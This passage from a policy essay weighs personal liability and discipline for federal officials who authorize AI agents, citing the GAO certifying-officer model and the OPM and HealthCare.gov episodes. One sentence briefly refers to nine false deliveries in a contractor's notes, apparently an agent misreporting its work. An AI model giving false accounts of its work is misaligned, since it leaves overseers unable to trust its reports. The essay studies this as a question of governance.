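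Liability can also penalize people for discovering risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that after-the-fact liability for developers is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their models. Similarly, if the nine false deliveries in the contractor's notes could be used against an official who read them, the official would be safest not asking for the notes.

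Federal law has one long-standing example of personal liability that avoids much of this. Certifying officers, who approve payments from the Treasury, may personally have to repay an improper payment. But GAO may relieve an officer who relied on official records and could not have discovered the error with reasonable diligence, and an officer in doubt may ask GAO for a decision before signing. This liability has not stopped the government from paying its bills. The arrangement works largely because it rewards officers for checking and because someone can usually look up whether a payment is legal. Nobody can look up how an agent is likely to behave in an untested situation, so a similar rule for authorizing officials could cover only the care they took, not how things turned out.

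Such a rule could rely on ordinary discipline instead of damages. An official would face discipline for signing without reading the test results, approving an untested use without recording why, letting an authorization lapse while the system kept running, or doing nothing after hearing of serious failures. An official who did the work but misjudged the risk would not. OPM's lapsed authorizations would have broken the rule even before hackers got in. Tavenner probably would not have broken it, since she had a written warning and set conditions, unless she knew of Fryer's advice to refuse and ignored it.

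A fair objection to judging officials by their files is that they may produce more paperwork without making more careful judgments, because the paperwork is easier. Random reviews in which an inspector general could question officials about the evidence would make that harder. Nobody appears to have studied how authorizing officials behave under different degrees of personal exposure, so the case for any version of the rule rests on reasoning and a few episodes.

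Those episodes also suggest that threatening the signer with discipline often targets the wrong person. The House Oversight Committee blamed the decision to override security warnings about HealthCare.gov on the rush to meet its announced launch date. The security chief who advised against launching had no power to stop it, and the data officer who complained about the Social Security copy was out of his job within days. If only the signer faces discipline, a superior can set an impossible date without risk and find a more willing signer. An agency could require anyone who overrides a recommendation against authorization to sign the authorization personally and face the same risk of discipline. In the Defense Department, that would apply to a leader who insisted on a 30-day deadline after the authorizing official had asked for more tests.
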